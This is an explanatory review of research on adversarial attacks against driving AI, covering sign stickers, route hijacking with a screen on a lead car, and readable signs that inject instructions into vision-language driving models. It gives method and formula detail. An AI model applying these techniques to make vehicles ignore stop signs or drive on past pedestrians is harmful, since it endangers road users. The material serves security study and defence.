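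The researchers computed each attack on two surrogates, the one-stage YOLOv5 and the two-stage Faster R-CNN. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two surrogates and five functions, running each three times. They ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 miles per hour, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. With unaltered signs, every function worked in every run.

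| Attack and surrogate | Published transfer rate | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, YOLOv5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
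| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in every run, both on Car 2's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never succeeded. Overall, 6 of 90 runs (6.67 per cent) succeeded, while the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent. The two averages measure different things, because the papers mostly counted frames in which another research model missed the sign, and this test counted whole drives past it. The published rates didn't predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest published rate but failed in all 30 of its runs, while RP2 had the lowest and succeeded against Car 2 in every run with one of its two patterns.

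Wang and colleagues can only speculate about why Car 2 was easier to fool than many research models. The manufacturer may have tuned its detector to avoid false alarms, or may still use an older design.

Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination well, since an attack that works half of the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Together, though, the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed all 84 runs, which would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if their average success rate were 5 per cent. More runs would have taken too long. Testing the 14 signs for one car took over two hours with three runs each, and the daylight would have changed during a much longer session.

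The 6.67 per cent average applies to an attacker who prints a pattern without testing it first. Someone who rents the same model as Car 2 and tries all six stop-sign patterns would find two that work reliably, so the average is a poor measure of the risk to that model's owners.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all cars sold by the five possible brands, but the team tested only four brands, and one model from each. Without the fifth brand, the share would be between about 19 and 30 per cent, depending on which brand it was. This lower range still assumes that all of a brand's models recognise signs in the same way.

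The team told all four manufacturers about the results and agreed with them not to name the cars. The paper doesn't include any reply from the companies. UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025) quoted co-author Alfred Chen on Waymo's more than 150,000 autonomous rides a week and the millions of Teslas with Autopilot. But the researchers tested the sign display in ordinary cars with driver assistance, not robotaxis, and those cars may or may not have included a Tesla.

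### How the cars remember signs

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some cars kept signs in memory. They parked each car, placed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and removed it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every run. As the car passed the spot, a speed limit appeared on the display or a stop sign disappeared from it. Car 1 did not keep the stop sign in memory in any run.

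They call this design spatial memorization. The memory lasts far longer than a tracker's, which would have dropped the sign within two or three seconds. This helps a driver because a lorry may block the view of a sign until the car is almost next to it.

On such a car, a hiding attack has to win every chance of detection, while an appearing attack needs only one.

Spatial memorization explains at most part of the low success rate. Car 1 didn't memorize signs, and still none of the six patterns fooled it, while Car 2, the only car that the attacks fooled, memorized both kinds of sign. Many of the other results probably occurred because the attacks didn't transfer from the surrogate models. Map data doesn't explain them, because the signs stood on a roof, where no map would show them.

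### The odds over a whole approach

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A hiding attack that succeeds each time with a probability of 90 per cent succeeds all ten times with a probability of 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. An appearing attack that succeeds each time with a probability of only 10 per cent succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the ten chances are independent, which they aren't on a real road. If a single cause, such as glare on the sticker, decided the outcome of all ten, the success rates would stay at 90 and 10 per cent. The true rates are probably between those figures and the calculated ones.

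To estimate system-level success from tests on a single detector, Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into two formulas. They divide the approach into n distance ranges and measure the attack's success rate per frame, f_i, in each. If the car can detect the sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to memorise a sign, it has m = d/(v·t) chances. The estimates for hiding and appearing attacks are

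SysHA = Π_i f_i^(m/n) and SysAA = 1 − Π_i (1 − f_i)^(m/n).

If an attack works in half of the frames at every distance and the car has two chances, a hiding attack succeeds 25 per cent of the time and an appearing attack 75 per cent. With five chances, the rates are 3.1 and 96.9 per cent. For the same f_i, an appearing attack does at least as well as a hiding attack if the car has one full chance or more, because a hiding attack must work at every chance and an appearing attack needs to work at only one.

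A slower car has more chances to memorise a sign, so the slow test on the roof probably made hiding the sign harder than it would be in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, and under 4 seconds at 30. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack has a 90 per cent chance of hiding it in each second, the formula gives the attack a success rate of about 9 per cent at 5 miles per hour and 68 per cent at 30. Motion blur and other effects of speed would also change the result, but the researchers didn't test them on the cars.

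The estimate also depends on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car experiment showed only that one second was enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over values of t from 0.05 seconds to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. For RP2 at 30 miles per hour, the formula gives about 15 per cent if the car needs a full second, 2 per cent if it needs half a second, and almost zero if it needs a quarter of a second.

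### Earlier attacks under the new measure

Wang and colleagues reprinted the three hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. The table compares the average success rate per frame with the estimate for the whole approach. The transfer figures are averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
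|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even with the gradients, RP2 and FTE would rarely hide a sign for a whole approach. SIB would still succeed almost half the time, so not every white-box attack is harmless by the new measure. RP2 and FTE do better by transfer than with gradients, but their white-box targets, YOLO v2 for RP2 and YOLOv5 for FTE, are not among the six transfer targets.

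A hiding attack can fail because it is weak at a single range of distances. RP2 hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Much of its success at long range was also not due to the stickers. The 2023 simulation study by Wang and colleagues has the same figures for RP2 at each distance, along with figures for an unaltered sign, which YOLO v2 never detected beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The average per frame counts misses that would have happened without the stickers as successes for the attacker, but a range with a rate of 100 per cent does not change the product of the rates across ranges, because it contributes a factor of 1.

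Per frame, SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. This order also reverses over a whole approach, where the appearing attack succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time and the hiding attack 45.1 per cent. When the attacks were transferred between models, the rates were 64.2 per cent for appearing and 12.4 per cent for hiding.

Some refinements matter little. The SIB study had proposed a nested pattern, with a small design for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. When the researchers added it to RP2's appearing attack, the success rate per frame rose by 22 percentage points, but the estimated success rate over the car's whole approach rose only from 98.2 to 100 per cent, because the simpler pattern already succeeded at least once in almost every approach.

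When a car remembers the signs it detects, a defence against hiding attacks has to restore the sign only once during the approach, but a defence against appearing attacks has to reject the false sign every time. If an attack makes one sign read as another, the timing depends on whether a later detection replaces the stored one. If the car keeps the first detection, the attack has to work when the car first detects the sign, far away. If later detections replace it, a false speed limit has to work just before the car passes the sign.

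All of these estimates depend on rebuilt attacks, and two reconstructions by the same group can evidently differ widely. The group's 2023 version of FTE hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 8.8 per cent of frames at 4 to 5 metres, while its 2024 version hid it in 88.9 per cent of frames at up to 5 metres.

### False signs on production dashboards

The 2024 study tested only hiding attacks on its cars, but other researchers have tried appearing attacks. Takami Sato and colleagues fooled one Tesla model earlier that year with pictures from an image generator. In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign, their disguised false sign, on the sign recognition of two leading car brands, with a false 5 km/h limit on one car and a false "children crossing" warning on another.

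The researchers placed the pictures straight ahead of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon. After each run, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, because a sign stored in one run could have counted as a success in the next. The false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen in 97 per cent of runs, although the researchers had designed the pictures without access to the cars' models.

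This result fits the prediction that memory helps appearing attacks, but it doesn't test that prediction directly, since DiffSign also transferred unusually well between research detectors. Ma and colleagues counted a run as successful when the sign appeared on the display, so the result doesn't show that the car would have braked.

### A car supplier's test in 2019

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, who worked for the car supplier Harman, attacked the sign recognition of one production car. They changed speed limit signs so that the car would read a different limit, and they could see only its model's final reading. They believed this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind.

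The engineers trained two sign classifiers on the speed limit signs in GTSRB and attacked them with the Carlini–Wagner loss and EoT, drawing new simulated views at every step. A penalty kept the changes grey so that they might pass for wear or sun damage. The engineers expected fewer than 5 per cent of the patterns to transfer, so they would have had to print hundreds of full-size signs, which would have been expensive. Instead, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90 per cent of the views, and the engineers chose some of these by hand and printed them.

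The car passed the signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert, and the engineers read its output from the CAN bus. Around 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. This figure covers only signs that had passed the screening, so it isn't the share of all patterns that would transfer.

Morgulis and colleagues' figure also isn't comparable with the 6.67 per cent from the later study, because they counted it as a failure if the car ignored the altered sign, which is what a hiding attack aims for. They also counted as successes some unexpected freezes, in which the system stopped working for about a minute. In both tests, patterns that fooled a car once tended to do so again, which favours an attacker who can try out many beforehand.

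### Does the car still stop?

A sign missing from the dashboard is dangerous if the driver relies on the display. For a car that stops by itself, the relevant test is whether it crosses the stop line. Wang and colleagues (2023) simulated this with a complete driving system. They filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. The simulator then randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rate.

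The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector, with ten runs at each speed of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The attacks hid the stop sign in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, but the car never crossed the stop line. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. In one test with the SIB attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was already following the sign before the car had to brake.

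The zero result depends partly on how hard the car brakes. A later test ran at 35 miles per hour with trackers that forget an object after five or six missed frames. FTE caused violations in 50 and 20 per cent of runs when the car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². A gentler stop takes more distance, so the car has to detect the sign earlier, when it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

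The researchers found two faults in how attackers had simulated a car's approach to a sign. One was that EoT had sampled all sign sizes equally, but a car doesn't see all sizes for equal times. If a sign of width L is at distance D, a camera with focal length f records it at size s = L·f/D. At constant speed, the time the car spends near size s is proportional to 1/s². The camera in the earlier example records the sign at 10 pixels from 200 metres, so the sign grows from 20 to 40 pixels between 100 and 50 metres and from 40 to 100 pixels between 50 and 20 metres. The car spends 62.5 per cent of this time in the 20-to-40-pixel range, but equal sampling gives that range only a quarter of the views.

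The other fault was wasting effort on distances that can't change the outcome, such as those where the car is too close to stop even if it detects the sign. SysAdv, the researchers' improved method, therefore uses only distances between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where the car must brake. It samples each sign size s with probability proportional to 1/s².

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, SysAdv |
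|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rise is about 70 percentage points. The 10 per cent result needed an extra loss term that makes the pattern smoother. At 25 miles per hour the car can stop within about 10 metres, so the attack has to work at close range, where hiding a sign is hardest. With T-shirts printed to hide pedestrians, the same changes raised the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision from 47 to 82 per cent.

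SysAdv is a white-box attack, and the simulated car drops a sign when its tracker does. Spatial memorization, in which a car stores the signs it has detected, would make the attack harder. In the 35 mph test on YOLOv5, SysAdv hid the sign in 93.4 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 metres, a stretch the car covers in about ten frames at 30 frames a second. If the frames were independent, the detector would find the sign at least once in about half of the approaches, and a car that needed only one detection to store a sign would then keep it. The 2024 tests don't establish whether one detection is enough.

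### Attacks on whole vehicles in the literature

Few studies report an attack that made the vehicle itself fail. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched for work published from 2017 to January 2024 and found 9,748 papers. Only 21 met their conditions. Among other conditions, the attack had to target a deep-learning model, and the study had to report a failure of the vehicle, such as a collision or a departure from the lane, rather than only a model's wrong output. The Harman test isn't among the 21.

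One review sorted papers on these attacks by 12 properties, including the target, the attacker's knowledge and the resulting failure. Eighteen of the papers concern cars and three concern drones. Most report attacks run in simulation, which is cheaper and safer than a road test and lets researchers record more of what happens. Most assume that the attacker has white-box access to the model but knows little about the rest of the vehicle.

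Only four papers describe attacks that count as black-box at the level of the model. The first attack added white dots to a road so that a car would take them for a lane line, the second projected images of people and signs onto the road, and the third used false lines painted at junctions and bends. The fourth altered the model's weights as well as the input images, so it is unclear why it counts as black-box.

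The assessors disagreed seriously about how to classify roughly 9 per cent of the entries before settling them. They list SysAdv among attacks that manipulate the model's input from inside the car, although its patterns are printed stickers and only the simulation altered the detector's output.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that in some studies, the attacker picks a model error that leads to a particular result, for example by reversing the sign of the steering angle so that the car leaves its lane. In others, the attacker causes any error and observes what the vehicle does. Thirteen of the 21 papers attack perception models such as detectors, and one attacks a system that controls a car's speed in congested traffic. The other seven attack end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into steering or other driving commands.

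## Driving models that output trajectories or text

An end-to-end driving model takes camera images, and usually the car's speed and a navigation instruction, and outputs a path or driving commands.

CILR and CILRS, two models from 2019, output numbers for steering and acceleration. Newer models usually predict waypoints, a series of positions the car should pass through, and a conventional controller converts them into driving commands. TCP, a small model with 26.6 million weights, predicts waypoints from a single front camera. TransFuser also uses LiDAR.

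Vision-language models take images and a written question as input and answer in text. An image encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, and a tokenizer splits the question into short pieces of text called tokens. A language model takes both as input and writes its answer one token at a time. DriveLM asks such a model a chain of questions about six camera images, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, before the model chooses an action. Vision-language-action models such as SimLingo also contain a language model, but they output waypoints.

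### Labels and scores for a path or a sentence

Like the output of a lane model, a steering angle has no label, so researchers choose a threshold δ and count an attack as successful if

d · ( m(x + τ) − m(x) ) > δ.

Here m(x) is the model's output for the picture x, τ is the perturbation, and d is +1 or −1, depending on the direction the attacker wants. An attacker who can read the steering angle has something like a score, because the angle changes slightly with every small change to the picture, while an attacker who sees only whether the car left its lane has just a label.

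A threshold in degrees can be hard to interpret because it may refer to the front wheels or to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far. Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles travels at 13 metres per second. If its front wheels turn 3.5° too far, after one second it is about 1.8 metres off its path, twice the 0.9 metres it had to spare in the lane example. If the 3.5° refers to the steering wheel, the car is only about 0.12 metres off.

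With text, the model may have to pick an action from a short list, such as "brake" or "continue". The chosen action is then the label and its probability is the score. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the attacker's loss for a wanted answer y* is a sum:

L = −Σ_t log p( y*_t | y*_1, …, y*_(t−1), x ).

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. A label-only attacker has two extra problems. Different sentences can mean the same thing, and a model that samples its words may give different answers to the same question about the same picture, so one reply is a noisy label.

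### Gradients against steering and speed together

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, give the attacker full white-box access. Their attack searches for one faint pattern that makes a model steer too far to the right and accelerate too much in every frame of a video. For each output i, the loss on one frame is

L_i = (1/β) · exp( −(1/β) · d_i · ( m_i(x + τ) − m_i(x) ) ),

with β set to 2. While the output is unchanged, the loss has a slope of 0.25. Once the output has moved two units in the wanted direction, the slope is 0.09. Frames that have hardly changed therefore have the most influence on the next step, which suits a pattern that has to work on all of them.

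When an attack optimizes one pattern against both steering and speed, one loss can fall much faster than the other and dominate the pattern. UniAda prevents this by comparing how far each loss has fallen from its starting value and giving more weight to the slower one. On CILRS, switching from equal to adaptive weights raised the average steering error from 22.2° to 29.2° and the speed error from 21.9 to 22.3 km/h.

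The experiments used 14 short videos, seven from the driving simulator CARLA and seven from real roads. The pattern could change each pixel value by up to 2 brightness steps in the simulated videos and up to 5 in the real ones. The table gives the share of frames in which the steering error exceeded each threshold.

| Steering error above | CILRS, simulated | CILR, simulated | MotionTransformer, real roads |
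|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5° | 96.3% | 90.5% | 33.5% |
| 14° | 89.5% | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| 21° | 76.5% | 62.2% | 8.3% |
| 28° | 45.4% | 45.1% | 5.3% |

The same attack on MotionTransformer succeeds on a third or a twentieth of the frames, depending on the threshold for success. MotionTransformer also takes optical flow (how pixels move between frames) as input, which the attack left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues think this may explain the weaker result.

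All the figures compare the model's output on an attacked frame with its own output on the clean frame. The tests didn't involve driving, so they don't show whether the model would have steered back once the car drifted. The attack also optimised each pattern on the video used to test it, which someone attacking a moving car wouldn't have in advance. The patterns transferred poorly from CILRS to CILR, although CILRS is CILR with one added component that predicts speed.

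### Gradients of the vision part only

An attacker may know part of a driving model without knowing the rest, for example if the manufacturer built it on a published image encoder. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker has access to the gradients of the model's vision transformer but not those of the planner that follows it. This is gray-box access in NIST's terms.

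Without the planner, the attacker can't compute how a change to the picture would alter the path. The attack, called AFM, instead maximises the change in the features that the transformer passes on:

‖ M ⊙ ( Φ(x′) − Φ(x) ) ‖².

Φ(x) stands for the features of the clean picture and Φ(x′) for those of the attacked one. The mask M gives triple weight to the lower 45 per cent of the feature map, where the road usually is. A second term gives more weight to the areas that the transformer's attention values mark as important. AFM changes the picture by adjusting the internal values of an image generator, which makes the changes smoother and harder to notice than PGD's.

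The researchers first measured how often the attacked path would lead to a collision, leave the road or stray too far from the lane. They then let SimLingo drive ten routes in CARLA while they attacked one frame in ten.

| Attack on SimLingo | Success on single pictures, daytime | Route completed while driving | Off-road rate | Runs in which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
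| PGD | 95.5% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 70% |
| DiffAttack, using an image generator | 60.0% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 70% |
| NCF, changing colours | 32.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| AFM | 87.1% | 17.3% | 40.1% | 60% |

NCF was the weakest attack on single images, but it kept the car from moving at all, so the car completed none of the route. NCF would rank first on route completion alone, although a stationary car is much less dangerous than one that leaves the road. AFM and PGD both did well on single images, but AFM made the car leave the road more than twice as often as PGD did.

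AFM takes about 6.7 seconds to prepare each image. If the driving model processes 20 frames a second, attacking one frame in ten leaves only half a second to prepare each image. The attack therefore works in a simulator that pauses while each image is prepared, but not on a live camera feed. Zeng and colleagues suggest printing patterns prepared in advance, but they tested only digital images.

They also describe AFM as close to a black-box attack, based on transfer tests between SimLingo and TransFuser. Patterns made on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser in 12.8 per cent of cases. Patterns made on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 46.7 per cent, but all six attacks compared scored between 45 and 51 per cent, and plain PGD scored highest. SimLingo may have been sensitive to most changes of that size. These results offer little support for the claim, though AFM's changes were harder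 to see.

### Steering the car behind

An attacker outside the car has no access to its waypoints but can watch where it goes. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the car's observed movements as feedback in an attack named JackZebra. The attacker's car drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its rear. The attacker tries to lead the victim to a different destination without a crash or any obviously strange driving.

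In the main version, the attacker knows the model's weights, perhaps from the make and model of the car, but can't see its live outputs or planned route. They prepare several patterns in advance, each pulling the model's predicted path towards one of five steering directions. During the drive, a rear-facing camera records how the victim responds, and software changes the pattern on the screen if the victim turns too much or too little.

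To make a pattern δ last through changes in the scene, the researchers optimise it against the least favourable conditions:

min over δ of max over δ_b, δ_s of L( y*, f(scene with pattern δ and background change δ_b, signals + δ_s) ).

The signals include the satellite position and navigation commands, and y* is the path the attacker wants. Adversarial training nests one problem inside another in the same way. Expectation over transformation would average over the surroundings instead of using the worst ones.

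Sun and colleagues used 13 routes in CARLA and planned three false destinations for each route, at distances of one, two and three intersections. A hijack succeeded if the car came within a small radius of the false destination, such as 6 metres, before time ran out.

| Intersections | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
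| All | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

The car turned in the intended direction after only about three quarters of the pattern changes, yet 87 per cent of the hijacks succeeded, because the attacker's software can correct an error with the next pattern. The success rate falls on longer routes, to 77 per cent with three intersections. If the intersections were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 92 per cent at each one and about 40 per cent over a trip with ten. Some failures came from simulator crashes, so the true rate may be higher.

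On one randomly chosen route, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of the other three, and reflected light from the low sun changed its colours in the third. The hijacked cars braked hard less often than unattacked cars on the same routes and ran no red lights. At two of five stop signs, the hijacked car stopped behind the attacker's car but didn't stop again at the line.

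When the attacker doesn't have the target model's weights, JackZebra depends on patterns made for another model also working on the target. Sun and colleagues prepared patterns on one version of TCP and used them on two others. With one target, the victim car completed the whole false route in all four cases. With the other, it completed between 79 and 100 per cent. All three versions use the same type of image network, so the test represents an attacker whose copy of the software is out of date. It provides little evidence about attacks on a car with an unrelated model.

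The physical test used a small robot car indoors, with a phone as the screen. TCP controlled the car over a wireless link, with instructions to drive straight ahead. In one room, the car's average steering angle changed from about 1° right to 20.5° left with the left-hand pattern and 13.1° right with the right-hand pattern. This shows that a camera can pick up the patterns from a real screen, but the robot had no route to follow and no traffic to handle.

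### Transfer attacks on models that answer in words

Attacks on vision-language models can target the meaning of a picture rather than any output of the model. An early study, *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), optimised patterns over many phrasings of the same question, because the attacker may not know how the car's software words it. It reported that the attack lowered the models' final score by 16.97 per cent with white-box access and 7.49 per cent with black-box access.

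In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose CAD, an attack that makes no queries to the target model. They argue that an attacker has neither the time nor the access to query the model in a moving car. CAD's surrogate models include CLIP, which DiffSign also uses.

First, a language model works backwards from a wrong decision. If the wrong decision is to drive through a junction, the language model writes a false prediction that would justify it and then a false description of the scene that would justify the prediction. The attack changes the picture so that CLIP places it closer to this text, by minimising

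1 − cos( E_v(x + δ), E_t(ŷ) ),

where E_v and E_t are CLIP's encoders for pictures and text, and ŷ is the false account. A second part of the loss reverses CLIP's judgement of whether the scene is safe. An attack that only made the car brake would be harmless if braking was the right response, so this part targets whatever the clean picture suggests.

Wang and colleagues tested CAD on three driving models, including DriveLM, and on general models such as GPT-4o. CAD beat the other attacks by 13.43 per cent on average. On a real test vehicle running an adapted vision-language model, patches on an obstacle reduced route completion by 61.11 per cent, and the vehicle drove into the obstacle. Wang and colleagues counted any fall in answer quality or any accident-prone behaviour as a success, so their results don't show that an attacker could make a car take a chosen action without querying the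 model.

Work on this level of access continues, for example in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026).

### Signs written for a language model

A model that reads text in its surroundings may treat a sign as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests this with plainly readable signs placed in the camera's view. The attacker can query the target model in advance and read its replies or logits, but has no access to its weights or gradients. The attacker also knows the system prompt, which contains the manufacturer's standing instructions to the model.

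The attacker searches for the wording and colours that make the model give the wanted answer on as many pictures as possible:

max over π of Σ_i [ 1 if f(p, g(I_i, π)) = y*_i, otherwise 0 ].

Here I_i is a picture, g adds the sign with settings π, and p is the system prompt. Like GRAPHITE, this label-only search combines many yes-or-no answers into a success rate that the attacker can improve. A second language model proposes wordings and uses the target's replies to improve them. An optimiser then tries random combinations of wording and colours, keeps the best, and concentrates its next attempts around them. Colours matter as well as wording, and in one example the same sign failed in one pair of colours and worked in another.

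In the driving test, a car using DriveLM's questions waits at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it. The right answer is to brake, and the attacker wants the model to drive on. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer on 81.8 per cent of the pictures used in the search. On pictures kept out of the search, the results were:

| Model behind DriveLM | Attacker's answer without a sign | With the sign |
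|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The sign raised GPT-4o's error rate by about 80 percentage points but InternVL's by only 18, because InternVL often made the dangerous choice even without it. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater weakness on new pictures to its better reading of text. If they are right, improving a model's reading could also make it easier to mislead with signs. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

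On a small robot car with printed signs, the attack made the model issue the wrong command, such as continuing instead of stopping, more than 87 per cent of the time. A full-size car would probably have other systems, such as emergency braking, that could override the command.

The five attacks give the attacker different kinds of access and count success in different units:

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker can observe | What counts as one attempt | Where it was tested |
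|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | All the weights | Every output and gradient | A video frame | Recorded videos |
| AFM | The vision transformer's weights | Its internal features | A picture or a route | Datasets and CARLA |
| JackZebra | The weights, or those of a related model | How the car behind moves | A route | CARLA and a small robot car |
| CAD | Surrogate models | Nothing | An answer or a route | Benchmarks and a test vehicle |
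| CHAI | The system prompt | Replies or logits | A picture | Datasets and a small robot car |

None of these studies shows a failure in a car now on sale.

### Defences

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that runs alongside the driving model and needs no access to its internal values. The detector compares the overlapping views of three cameras, which should show the same objects, and compares each frame with the one before. It then classifies the input as normal or as one of three attacks.

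Three attacks alter the camera image without querying the driving model. The first imitates the blur that sound waves cause when they disturb a camera's image stabiliser, the second imitates the coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and the third adds false objects as faint digital patterns. On one 1,130-metre route in CARLA, they cut the driving scores of the end-to-end models TransFuser and Interfuser by up to 99 per cent, although both models also use LiDAR. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each offence. For example, a car that completes 80 per cent of the route, hits one pedestrian (0.5) and runs one red light (0.7) scores 80 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28.

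Sahu and colleagues report that their detector is more accurate and faster than earlier ones. It is probably weakest against attacks that use real objects, such as the pattern on JackZebra's screen or the words on CHAI's signs. These would look the same from every camera and move naturally from frame to frame, so they wouldn't break the consistency it checks. The detector is better suited to catching tampering with the camera or its data, such as AFM's single altered frames. If it detects such tampering, the car could sound an alarm or stop safely.

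Sun and colleagues tested JackZebra against local gradient smoothing, a filter that blurs areas of unusually strong contrast, where patches tend to stand out. The filter added about 11 milliseconds per frame and reduced successful hijacks from 13 to 9 out of 14. In the four additional failures, the victim car missed the false destination but had already followed 98 to 99 per cent of the false route. The patterns weren't optimised against this filter, so an adaptive attack might do better.

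To defend against route hijacking, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing the camera's view with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors over a longer period. A car that was meant to turn left but went straight on can detect the error from its position alone. The check would have to allow for diversions, but an attacker can't defeat it by changing the image on the screen ahead.

Signs like CHAI's are harder to filter out because a car has to obey some written instructions, such as those at roadworks. Burbano and colleagues call for filters, better model training and defences with provable guarantees. A simpler precaution would be to let text influence the car's route or speed but never cancel braking for a person another sensor has detected.
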